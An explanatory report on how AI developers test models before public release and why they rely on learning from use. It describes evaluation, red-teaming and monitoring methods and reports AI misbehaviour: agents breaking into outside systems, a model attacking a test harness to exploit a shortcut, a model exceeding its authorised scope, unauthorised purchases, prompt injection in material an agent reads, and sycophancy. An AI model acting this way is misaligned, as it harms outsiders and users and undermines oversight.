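# Why AI companies release systems to the public without closed trials on ordinary people, and what this leaves unknown

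## What is tested before an AI system is released to the public?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer the public chatbots and other artificial intelligence (AI) systems built on large language models, which are programs that learn to produce language from very large amounts of text. These companies test each new model before releasing it, and usually publish some of the results at a major launch. The tests cover, for example, how well the model writes code, whether it will help with a cyberattack, and how it responds to someone who mentions suicide.

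Large developers routinely do closed testing, which means any test of a system before the general public can use it, though a company sometimes allows only days for parts of it. Companies seldom run controlled trials of a system's effects on people. In a randomised controlled trial, researchers assign people by chance to use something or go without it, then compare the two groups so that they can attribute a difference in outcome to the thing itself.

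Such a trial would measure outcomes for ordinary members of the public, or "civilians" in a loose, non-military sense. The word covers everyone who uses an AI system or is affected by it, except company staff, paid testers and people who have agreed to take part in a study. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) draws on cases including one in which a chatbot's replies supported a user's thoughts of homicide over more than 5,000 messages. The target of such thoughts could be someone who has never used the chatbot. OpenAI said in 2025 that it may alert the police when its reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others.

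AI systems can also harm outsiders without a malicious user. In the summer of 2026 it emerged that OpenAI's agents, systems that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The disclosures that followed included the hacking of an Australian government website, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the strict controls the company then placed on training and evaluation. Training and evaluation both come before release, so a system may harm the public before the public can use it.

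### The path to release

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem on a faulty update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, describes how the company prepares a model for release. Engineers take a model that has already learned from a large body of text and tune it on examples of good answers. They then have it answer prompts, score the answers on several reward signals (such as correctness, safety and whether users like them) and adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. As of May 2025, OpenAI tested each candidate model with offline evaluations, hands-on testing by experts, safety evaluations (with red teaming for some models) and small A/B tests. Other steps come before, between and after these checks, and the order varies.

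The first people to use a new model are often the company's own staff, who work with it, for instance as a coding agent. What they notice helps the company decide whether to go further and what safeguards outside users will need. OpenAI did not list this step in May 2025, but its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats internal deployment as a separate stage between research and external deployment. OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, had to pass alignment tests before staff could use it. These tests check whether a model stays within the limits people set for it. The company then kept access narrow for a while.

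In an offline evaluation, engineers score a model's answers to a fixed set of prompts, with no live users, and often have another model do the scoring. OpenAI used such tests for mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and described the scores as a proxy for how useful the model would be. The scores help the company decide whether a new model is better than the one it would replace. A separate set of safety evaluations could block a launch. In May 2025 these mostly covered harm by malicious users, along with answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. Tests for deception and for hallucination, the invention of false facts, served mainly to track progress. Companies often test the model alone, without the rest of the product. OpenAI ran its main safety benchmarks on Astra without the safeguards that users would have, and *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026)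 found that access to web search alone affects a model's output.

Expert testing is less formal. Experienced model designers on staff talk with the candidate model at length and judge whether it behaves as the company wants, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks". The company considers their impressions when deciding whether to launch, but in May 2025 those impressions were not binding.

In red teaming, testers deliberately try to make a system behave harmfully. The testers may be employees, outside specialists or, increasingly, other models. The company uses the successful attacks to fix the model or strengthen the safeguards around it before deciding on release. For Astra, OpenAI used automated attackers that read each answer and changed tactics over several turns. It counted the model as successful against *n* attempts only if the model gave no unsafe help in any of them. This is a strict standard,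 because a model that gives unsafe help once in a hundred tries would pass a test of a hundred independent attempts only about 37% of the time.

OpenAI also checks its most capable models for capabilities that could cause catastrophe, under a policy called the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the tracked capabilities as biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches the "High" level in any of them until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". Loneliness that deepens over a year would probably not meet that last condition. OpenAI can address such harms in other ways, but they fall outside the process with the most power to stop a release.

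Outside evaluators also test some models before release. Some are nonprofits with specialist knowledge, such as SecureBio in biology, and others are government bodies, such as the American CAISI and the British AISI, which OpenAI lists among its partners. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), they contribute new ways to probe a system and more precise estimates of capability and risk. A developer can fix the problems they find or postpone the launch.

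Ordinary people normally first take part in testing during the A/B test, when the company gives a small share of live users the new version and compares their behaviour with that of users on the old one. Users can be included without volunteering. When OpenAI decided to extend one update to everyone, it considered test users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between answers shown side by side, and their patterns of use.

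Some systems go to invited users first. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a few vetted customers and planned to extend it to all approved customers of the same programme over the following weeks. Invited users can find faults that staff missed, and the company can delay wider access while it fixes them. At full release, anyone eligible may use the system, and the company monitors it. OpenAI's offline tests use conversations close to a worst case, while its online measurements after launch can show how common a problem is and how users' behaviour shifts.

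Few candidates go through all of these tests. OpenAI said in 2025 that it used red teaming for frontier models and risky new kinds of product. But the company also made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after launching it. Updates like these could go to every ChatGPT user after offline tests, vibe checks, the standard safety evaluations and an A/B test.

### What OpenAI has added since

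In its May 2025 post-mortem, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests) to its release process, and that problems with behaviour or personality could from then on block a launch even when the A/B results looked good. It also planned, in some cases, an "alpha" phase for users who opted in.

In October of that year the company widened its baseline tests to cover emotional reliance on the chatbot and mental health emergencies other than suicide. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), more than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal answers, analysing the model's responses and rating their safety. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed over 1,800 responses, and any two of them agreed on whether a response was acceptable 71% to 77% of the time,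 so even the expert standard is somewhat imprecise.

Since June 2026, engineers have also tested models by replaying real conversations, because hand-picked hard prompts are a poor guide to how often a model will misbehave in ordinary use. They take recent chats, remove identifying details, replace the old model's reply with a new one from the candidate model, and count the undesired behaviours. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports forecasts for 20 such behaviours that the company registered before it released GPT-5.4 Thinking, along with retrospective checks on earlier models. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or as about 7. The method cannot measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

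By autumn 2026, the tests focused more on particular groups of users. OpenAI scored Astra on six categories of risk to people under 18, including eating disorders and emotional reliance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published in October, includes mental health benchmarks in which a simulated user has a sustained conversation with the model. In November, the company let assessors from four outside organisations work with its internal systems. According to ITPro, they are assessing whether models covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's own tests and monitoring would detect this, and none of the four is assigned to study users.

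### System cards

Much of what outsiders know about these tests comes from system cards, in which developers report the tests they ran on a model before release. OpenAI publishes them for its big launches and, according to its governance framework, now ties part of its reporting to legal rules in California and the European Union. There is no common standard for what an evaluation report must contain, and companies may give few details of how they reached a result. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and one of OpenAI's four assessors, told NPR that transparency was "quite poor overall".

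The scores are also easy to misread. Developers fill safety tests with conversations that earlier models handled badly, so a model that passes 97% of them will not necessarily fail in 3% of real conversations. OpenAI warns of this in the Astra card. Cards can also change after release. Nineteen days after the launch, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark after finding that it had set up the test wrongly.

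### Testing a model and testing its effects

Nearly all of these checks examine the model's output. For example, testers can send a model the same request for help with self-harm a thousand times before release and count how often it refuses and offers a crisis line. OpenAI did something similar in October 2025, with more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. Its automated graders marked 91% of the updated GPT-5's answers as compliant with the behaviour the company wanted, compared with 77% for the previous version.

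Examining a chatbot's replies, however many, can't show whether lonely people who talk with it every evening see their friends less after a month. Lonely people may drift away from friends for reasons unrelated to the chatbot, so researchers would have to assign some of them at random to the chatbot and the rest to something else, then compare the two groups. Academic researchers have run similar studies. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people spent three weeks either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or doing a control activity, while researchers tracked their social health and their relationships with other people. Replika was already the most popular companion chatbot in the United States at the time. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), also a randomised study, measured loneliness,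 time with other people, emotional dependence on the AI and problematic use.

A good result on a test of a model's replies does not show how those replies affect people. OpenAI published an example of a good reply to a user who prefers talking to AIs over people, in which the chatbot says it is there to add to the good things people give, not to replace them. A grader would rightly pass that reply, but the test does not measure whether the user then calls a friend. The names of tests can obscure this limit. OpenAI added a test called "Emotional Reliance", which scored whether the model produced text that the company's policy on unhealthy attachment disallows, but did not measure any user's reliance.

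*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that evaluations with human participants typically use them to rate a model's output. Google, for example, asked experts to judge its Gemini models' answers to 50 adversarial questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Evaluations of this kind test the model's answers but do not examine what a person could go on to do with its help.

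Evaluators can make safety tests somewhat more realistic by taking account of who is asking. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) had three leading models answer questions about health and money. Another model rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for a user with a specified background. Answers that scored 5 ("safe") for the generic user dropped to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when the user was highly vulnerable. The researchers had not validated the AI judge against human experts on a large scale, and they advise caution about the exact size of the gap, but it appeared in both subjects and for all three models. This suggests that answers rated safe for a generic user can be unsafe for some real users. However, the ratings are only estimates of risk, and the study did not follow anyone who acted on the advice.

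Tests with simulated users have a similar limit. They can show that a chatbot grows steadily more agreeable over fifty messages, which a test of single answers would miss. But *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that simulated distress or dependence does not establish distress or dependence in people. Replaying old conversations has a related problem. Engineers regenerate a single reply, and the person who wrote the original message never sees it, so the test cannot show any change the new model would have caused in that person over the following weeks.

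The A/B test is the only item on the May 2025 list that compares groups of live users, so it is the closest thing in the process to a controlled trial. It differs from one mainly in the choice of outcomes. OpenAI compared ratings, preferences and usage, which show how much people like and use the product. Someone who had begun to rely on the chatbot in place of friends would presumably use it more and might well rate it highly, so the new version would look like an improvement on those measures.

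## How much closed testing have major releases had?

The table below covers nine systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Companies have no standard way to measure closed testing, so the lengths are only roughly comparable. A figure may count the months a company worked on a model after training it, or the days one group of testers had with it. For some systems, the clearest figure is how long the company restricted access.

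| System | Time in testing or restricted access | Who tested | What they tested | How access widened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI, February 2019) | Nine months from the smallest version to the largest | Staff and outside research partners | Misuse, bias, how credible people found the text | Four versions of increasing size, all free to download |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, June 2020) | About 17 months by invitation | Staff and invited developers | Mainly misuse through customers' products | Waiting list, which OpenAI dropped in November 2021 |
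| ChatGPT (OpenAI, November 2022) | No invitation-only stage | Staff and contractors | Quality and safety of replies | Free "research preview", open to the public at once |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, March 2023) | About six months | Staff and more than 50 outside experts | Harmful answers, cybersecurity, biological risk | Paying ChatGPT users first, with a waiting list for developers |
| o3 (OpenAI, April 2025) | Days for some testers, according to the Financial Times | Staff and outside groups | Risks and performance | Paying ChatGPT users and developers |
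| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, April 2026) | No general release planned at launch | Anthropic, then selected companies | Coding, reasoning, cybersecurity | Restricted to a consortium |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, September 2026) | A restricted period inside OpenAI, then a short one with selected organisations | Staff, automated attackers, outside testers | Cyberattacks, obedience to limits, sensitive conversations | Selected organisations, then paying ChatGPT users |
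| Gemini 4 Argon (Google, September 2026) | About two weeks with trusted partners | Staff, internal and external red teams | Misuse for cyberattacks and for weapons | Cyber defenders, then developers and paying subscribers |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI, planned for October 2026) | Shelved before release | OpenAI | Whether the model stayed within its authorised scope | None |

### GPT-2, GPT-3 and ChatGPT

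When OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, it published only the smallest of four versions, which had 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). OpenAI feared that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media, according to its paper *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). It released the version with 355 million parameters in May, the one with 774 million in August and the one with 1.5 billion in November.

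OpenAI hoped the delay would allow time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt, according to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). MIT Technology Review reported that the company first withheld the full model and only in May changed its position to a "staged release". Some researchers thought the caution was sensible, while others thought it was a publicity stunt.

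In August 2019, partway through the staged release, OpenAI said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version might change its plan to publish the full model. By November it had found minimal evidence of misuse, and it published the full model. That finding is hard to interpret, because people who post machine-written text to deceive others have reason to hide where it came from.

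In one study from this period, OpenAI's partners at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from different versions of GPT-2. When OpenAI released the largest version, it reported that this version had scored 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version. The small difference between the top two scores gave the company some reason to think that the full model would not be much more persuasive than the one already public. But the survey measured first impressions, so it could not show whether readers would act on a false story.

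Anyone could download each version of GPT-2, so OpenAI could not take one back. It kept GPT-3 on its own servers and let invited developers send text to it through an application programming interface (API), so it could cut off a customer who misused the model. Stability AI gave people hosted access to its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 before releasing the model's weights (its parameters), but someone leaked the weights 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

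The GPT-3 stage lasted far longer than any later one in the table, but it limited only which developers could build with the model. Ordinary people could use the model through those developers' products, such as the text adventure game AI Dungeon.

OpenAI dropped the invitation stage for ChatGPT. It called the product a research preview and made it free to the public, partly to learn from their feedback. About a million people signed up within five days. Staff and contractors had tested the model's replies, but no one had seen how people would behave with a fluent, free chatbot at that scale.

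### GPT-4, o3 and the Financial Times report

OpenAI spent about six months testing and improving GPT-4 before announcing it in March 2023. More than 50 outside experts, in fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk, tried to make it produce harmful output. Some members of the public were already using GPT-4 before the announcement, because Microsoft had built an early version into its Bing search engine in February.

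In April 2025, shortly before OpenAI released its reasoning model o3, the Financial Times reported that the company had cut its testing time to days, citing eight people familiar with the process. According to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), they said testing had become less thorough, with less time and fewer resources for reducing risks. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* adds that some evaluators had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. The word "reckless" in the headline came from a current tester, who thought the company should be growing more cautious.

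OpenAI told the Financial Times that automated tests had sped up its evaluations and that it tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. When Obsolete, an AI newsletter, asked about the story the following week, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the newly updated Preparedness Framework.

All eight people were unnamed, so outsiders cannot check what each of them saw or how typical it was. They may also have been describing different things, since an outside group might get a nearly finished model for four days while staff have worked on earlier versions for months. This weakens the comparison with GPT-4. But OpenAI gave a reason for the shorter time in its reply and did not deny it, so testing had probably become quicker for at least some people.

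Automation can probably make up for part of the difference. Engineers can run a fixed set of prompts in hours, and a shorter test need not be worse. People cannot as easily speed up the search for problems that nobody has thought of yet. One GPT-4 tester told the Financial Times that some dangerous capabilities became apparent only two months into testing.

The public sometimes learns even less about a model's testing than it did about o3's. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in early 2025 without a model card, which is Google's name for a system card. Fortune (2025) pointed out that the company had promised at an international summit in Seoul to disclose its models' capabilities, limitations and risk assessments. A spokesperson said that Google had tested the model before release, which may well have been true, but outsiders had no results to examine at the time. Google now publishes a card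 for the model, dated June 2025.

### The restricted releases of 2026

In 2026 developers went back to releasing some of their strongest models to small groups first. Anthropic began in April with Claude Mythos Preview, which it withheld from the public but made available to a consortium of technology companies called Project Glasswing, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026). Anthropic considered the model "strikingly capable" of finding and exploiting flaws in existing software, and wanted the consortium to strengthen important code against such capabilities. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic also published a 244-page model card, its first for a model it was not selling.

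OpenAI then planned to start with a preview of GPT-5.6 for a small group of partners. The Information called this approach a "new normal" after a confrontation between the Trump administration and Anthropic.

GPT-6 Astra followed in September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability under the Preparedness Framework. With suitable tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person directing each step. According to its launch announcement, OpenAI opened the model to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and promised it to paying ChatGPT users over the following days. The public version refuses requests for advanced hacking help.

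Most of the delay for Astra came earlier, inside the company. OpenAI paused any internal use of Astra that did not meet its new safeguards until staff brought it into compliance. It also monitored every task in which the model used tools, with people on call who could stop it, and then built similar monitoring for outside customers. In one test, engineers simulated Astra's behaviour on more than 54,000 tasks staff had given Codex, the company's coding agent. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI treats this mainly as evidence about risk inside the company, because outside customers use the model differently.

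A release can also change after its tests. On 29 September OpenAI added an appendix to Astra's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. People may relate differently to such an agent than to a chatbot that waits for a question, even though the underlying model is the same.

The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September, in a story Reuters relayed, that OpenAI had shelved the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope people had authorised. If the report is accurate, this is the table's clearest case of closed testing preventing a public release. The company could observe the fault directly by giving an agent a task with limits and recording whether it went beyond them.

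Google released Gemini 4 Argon to the public within about two weeks of starting its restricted release. *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that thousands of Google employees had used it beforehand. At the end of September, Google offered it to members of its Fairwind Program, which gives early access to defenders such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services. These defenders received a version without the usual cyber guardrails, according to *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Help Net Security, 2026). Internal and external red teams tested the safeguards against cyber misuse and against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google was also taking part in the US government's voluntary process for pre-release access to models.

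On 13 October Google widened access to developers, businesses and subscribers. The title of the announcement in *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) included the words "now available for everyone", but Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* points out that people using the free version of Gemini still could not use the model. The cheapest subscription with access cost $20 a month in the United States. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a public list of the company's cards, also dates Argon's card 13 October.

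These restricted releases have two purposes. One is to give defenders a head start, so that a hospital, for example, can fix its software before attackers get a similar tool. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes early access largely in these terms. The other purpose is to learn about the model itself, and Google adjusted Argon's guardrails in response to early testers. Security specialists are a sensible choice for the first purpose, but they are a poor sample for learning how the model affects a teenager doing homework or a widower who wants company in the evening.

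A company's choice of testers can also limit the feedback it gets. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposes that a neutral "staged release board" should decide who gets early access, partly because auditors may fear losing that access if they publish unflattering results. The developers themselves chose the first organisations to use Mythos Preview, Astra and Argon.

Substantial research on a system's social effects generally takes several weeks or months, and sometimes years, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*. Argon's two weeks of testing could reveal a broken safeguard, but they would have been too short for most such research even if Google had invited ordinary people to take part.

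### What the 2026 system cards report about users

Astra's system card includes tests on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, in which a simulated user holds a long conversation with the model and responds to its answers. Many earlier tests fixed the conversation in advance and scored only the last reply, but OpenAI now checks every reply and publishes the share that comply with its policies. The newer method is useful because OpenAI had previously found that its safeguards worked less well in long conversations (TechBriefly, 2025). Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all three areas.

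The score gives every reply equal weight. If a model encouraged self-harm in one of its fifty replies in a conversation, 98% of its replies would count as safe. A company would need to read that reply to learn how serious the failure was.

OpenAI applies stricter rules to users under 18 than to adults. The model should not engage in romantic roleplay with them or present itself as a substitute for real relationships, and it should encourage teenagers who need support to talk to a parent, teacher or counsellor. Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six test categories for this age group, with the largest gains on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges.

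OpenAI ran these tests with the protections for under-18s switched on. In ordinary use, those protections depend on the system knowing or predicting that someone is under 18, so the scores do not cover a fifteen-year-old whom the system mistakes for an adult. Many of the prompts came from difficult conversations that real users had already had, but those users did not take part in the test.

None of these parts of the card describes a study in which people used Astra and researchers then measured their loneliness, sleep or dependence. The past conversations came from people, and human red teamers wrote hard requests. The users in the long conversations were simulated.

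Google's model cards have a similar limit. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) and *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (August 2026) list safety results from automated evaluations but not from human evaluators.

### Has testing grown only for hacking and weapons?

The record partly supports the view that closed testing has grown for hacking and biological weapons but remains limited for effects on people. Mythos Preview, Astra and Argon started with restricted access because of concern about cyberattacks. Nothing in the table suggests that a company has restricted a model because of what it might do to lonely users or children.

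Astra's card also includes specific, demanding tests of agents. In one, OpenAI gave agents extremely hard hacking problems and planted a tempting shortcut in the surrounding test system, which they were not allowed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that system in 55.4% of runs at its highest setting, and Astra did so in none. Gray Swan, an outside company, tried 1,810 selected attacks that hide malicious instructions in material an agent reads. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

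But testing for risks to ordinary users has also grown. When OpenAI widened its standard tests in October 2025, it reported that the updated GPT-5 complied with its policy on emotional reliance in 97% of test cases, up from 50%, and with its policy on psychosis, mania and similar symptoms in 92%, up from 27%. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* notes that these figures came from automated evaluations. Within a year, Astra's card also included the long simulated conversations and the separate tests for under-18s.

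Some tests of agents also directly protect ordinary people from harms unrelated to hacking or weapons, such as losing money because an agent bought the wrong thing. OpenAI measured how often models made unauthorised transactions in realistic office and web-browsing tasks. Without the policy that tells an agent when to ask for approval, the rate was 38.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 6.8% for Astra. With the policy, which is on by default for users, the rates were 7.4% and 4.3%.

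Google's severe-risk testing also covers some effects on people. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's policy for the most dangerous capabilities, tracks harmful manipulation as a form of misuse, and manipulation works by changing what people believe or do. Google DeepMind had already tested Gemini 3 Pro for manipulation, alongside weapons and cyberattacks. But the framework covers only models that someone could misuse to cause severe harm, so slow harms such as growing dependence probably fall outside it, as they do with OpenAI's framework.

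The science of testing models for weapons risk is also unsettled. To estimate how much a model might help someone build a weapon, Google DeepMind drew on published literature, case studies, expert surveys and its staff's judgement, and it describes the estimates as highly uncertain because so little historical data exists. Researchers cannot ethically let people try to build a real weapon to see whether a chatbot helps. They can more easily ask consenting adults to use a chatbot for a month and compare them with people who do not, as the academic studies of companion chatbots show.

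The length of testing does not fit the hypothesis well either. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had less time for all its safety tests in 2025 than in 2023, including those for dangerous capabilities. The number of tests has clearly risen since GPT-2, but automation lets a company run many more tests in less time, so the number is a poor guide to how long anyone spent looking for unexpected problems.

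GPT-2's release in 2019 counts most against the idea that closed testing has steadily improved. Much of OpenAI's worry was about the model's effect on readers, and the company's partners studied people's reactions to its text before OpenAI published the full model. Astra is far more capable and its card is far longer, but the card's sections on emotional reliance and mental health contain no equivalent study.

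## Why do companies release first and learn from use?

Since ChatGPT, OpenAI has relied much more on what it learns after a release than it did with GPT-2. It calls this approach iterative deployment, which means releasing one system after another to the public and learning from real use how to make the next one safer. It has defended this on safety grounds in several texts since 2022. Companies also gain commercially from releasing early, and the threat of lawsuits affects what they want to find out.

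### The safety argument

Developers are poor at predicting how people will use a new system. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes nearly two years of offering GPT-3 to outside developers. OpenAI had prepared mainly for misuse that researchers had warned about, such as misleading political content. But it then stopped hundreds of users trying to misuse the model for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and roleplaying racist fantasies.

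OpenAI also made a poor guess when it designed its safeguards against propaganda. Past propagandists had written long misleading articles by hand, so the company limited the length of the text GPT-3 could produce. A pilot study of longer texts then showed that these limits made little difference to how often people broke the company's rules, and OpenAI came to believe that short posts could be the greater risk. More months of staff testing might not have corrected the mistake, since the testers would probably have made the same guess.

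In *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), OpenAI wrote that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab" because it cannot predict all the ways people will use or abuse its technology. A trial can also miss rare harms. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 10,000, a trial of 1,000 people would probably include no cases, but about 100 of the million people who signed up for ChatGPT in its first five days would have been harmed.

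Gradual release is also supposed to give society time to adapt. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI argued that people, policymakers and institutions need to experience these systems to adjust the economy, write regulations and decide what they want "while the stakes are relatively low". A school, for example, can hardly write a sensible rule about AI-written essays before its teachers have seen any. OpenAI wanted to keep society from meeting a very powerful system for the first time with only one chance to handle it well.

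In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI added a claim about the pace of progress. It had once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is generally smarter than humans, to arrive in a sudden jump, but it now expected a series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last. If progress is continuous in this way, the faults of one system are good evidence about the next, and a company that withholds a system gives up that evidence. OpenAI concluded that in such a world "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

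OpenAI also set limits on the argument. In 2023 it wrote that it would change its plans significantly if the balance between the benefits and harms of release shifted. In 2025 it wrote that it might restrict a riskier model to trusted users or controlled settings, and a year and a half later it did roughly that with GPT-6 Astra.

### Harms that build up slowly

Learning from use is a good way to reduce harm if the company notices harm quickly, can undo it, and exposes only people who have accepted the risk. OpenAI could see spam for fake medicine in GPT-3's output and cut off the customer who had asked for it. Emotional dependence on a chatbot is much harder to handle this way.

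A company sees a user's conversations but not the rest of their life. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer, died in February 2026, and her parents are suing OpenAI. They allege that by 2025 she was sending ChatGPT more than 1,500 messages a week and speaking with them less, according to Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o's alleged role in woman's death* (2026). OpenAI could have counted her messages, but only her family could have noticed any drop in contact, so in data from millions of users such cases would show up only as heavier use.

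Warning signs in the conversations help only if someone acts on them. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) describes the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025. His parents allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, rising from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. If they are right, the company's software had detected the problem months before he died.

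OpenAI can withdraw a model from its own servers within hours, but this does not undo the model's effects on people who used it. The company removed GPT-4o from the consumer version of ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, 21 months after launching it. Someone who had let friendships lapse in that time would have to rebuild them, and some of those most attached to the model may have found its removal painful. Dependence is still easier to reverse than many harms, particularly death, since a lonely person can make new friends.

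Adults choose to use a chatbot and can usually stop. OpenAI told users early on that ChatGPT might be inaccurate, so they could accept that risk. But the company cannot tell users how likely they are to become dependent if nobody has measured it. Children are less able to accept these risks, yet in 2023 OpenAI's rules allowed anyone over 13 to use its tools with a parent's approval, while the company was still "looking into verification options". People harmed by someone else's use of a chatbot have not agreed to the risk.

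Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Politico in 2026 that society should tolerate "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people's agency. HPPR's *Kansas attorney general and others move to sue OpenAI in state courts* (2026) reports that Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, quoted the remark when she announced a lawsuit against OpenAI, and said she would not let the company use children as "lab rats". The appeal to agency is a reasonable defence when an informed adult takes a risk for their own benefit, but a poor one when the person harmed is a child or a stranger.

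The "lab rats" comparison gives the companies too much credit in one respect. Researchers who experiment on people normally have to get their consent, decide in advance what to measure, and keep a comparison group that does not get the new system. A company that simply releases a product does none of this, so the public bears the risk of an experiment and society learns much less than it would from one.

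The best defense of releasing first is that closed trials are also bad at finding slow harms. A four-week trial cannot detect a problem that takes a year to appear, and a one-year trial would have taken up more than half of the 21 months GPT-4o was available. During that year, people who would have benefited from the model would have gone without it or used a rival's. This is a good argument against holding back every system until slow harms are ruled out, but a company can release early and still study users carefully afterward.

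### Two critics of the argument

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, was the first author of the company's 2022 defence of learning from use. He praised most of the 2025 text but strongly objected to what it implied about GPT-2. In it, OpenAI attributed its caution in 2019 to its old belief that AGI would arrive suddenly, and called that caution "outsized" relative to the model's apparent power. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* that Brundage replied that no part of the GPT-2 decision rested on that belief. OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared lessons at each one, which he considered fully consistent with iterative deployment.

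Brundage was mainly worried about the burden of proof. He thought the text encouraged people to treat concerns as alarmist and to "just keep shipping" unless there was "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers". OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

A defender of OpenAI could answer that someone has to bear the burden of proof, and that no closed test can prove a system safe. If companies had to bear that burden, they might never release anything, and the public would lose real benefits. GPT-2 also turned out to do little visible harm, but OpenAI learned that only by releasing smaller versions first and looking for misuse, which delayed the full release by nine months. Brundage's worry is especially serious for slow harms such as dependence, which is never an imminent danger, so a rule that requires evidence of imminent danger will never stop a release because of it.

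In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with OpenAI that making current models available, with proper precautions, does more good than harm, but disagreed about where its reasoning leads. He thought OpenAI released models early "primarily" for business reasons, and that it was essentially a coincidence that the safety argument currently supported early release.

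Mowshowitz expects some future models to differ sharply from earlier ones, so that old safeguards stop working just as failures become more dangerous. He argued that iterative deployment is useful only if a company also uses it to work out when to stop. In his view, OpenAI did not know what GPT-2 would do, so it tested whether the model was harmless while it could still hold something back. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that learning from releases works best when a company releases often and changes little each time, but that OpenAI's next system might differ greatly from the last.

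OpenAI can fairly reply that profiting from an argument does not make it a bad one. It had also said in advance that it might restrict riskier models, and it did so in 2026, but mainly in response to cyber risk. The commercial and safety reasons may already conflict over emotional dependence, because users who depend on a chatbot are more likely to remain customers.

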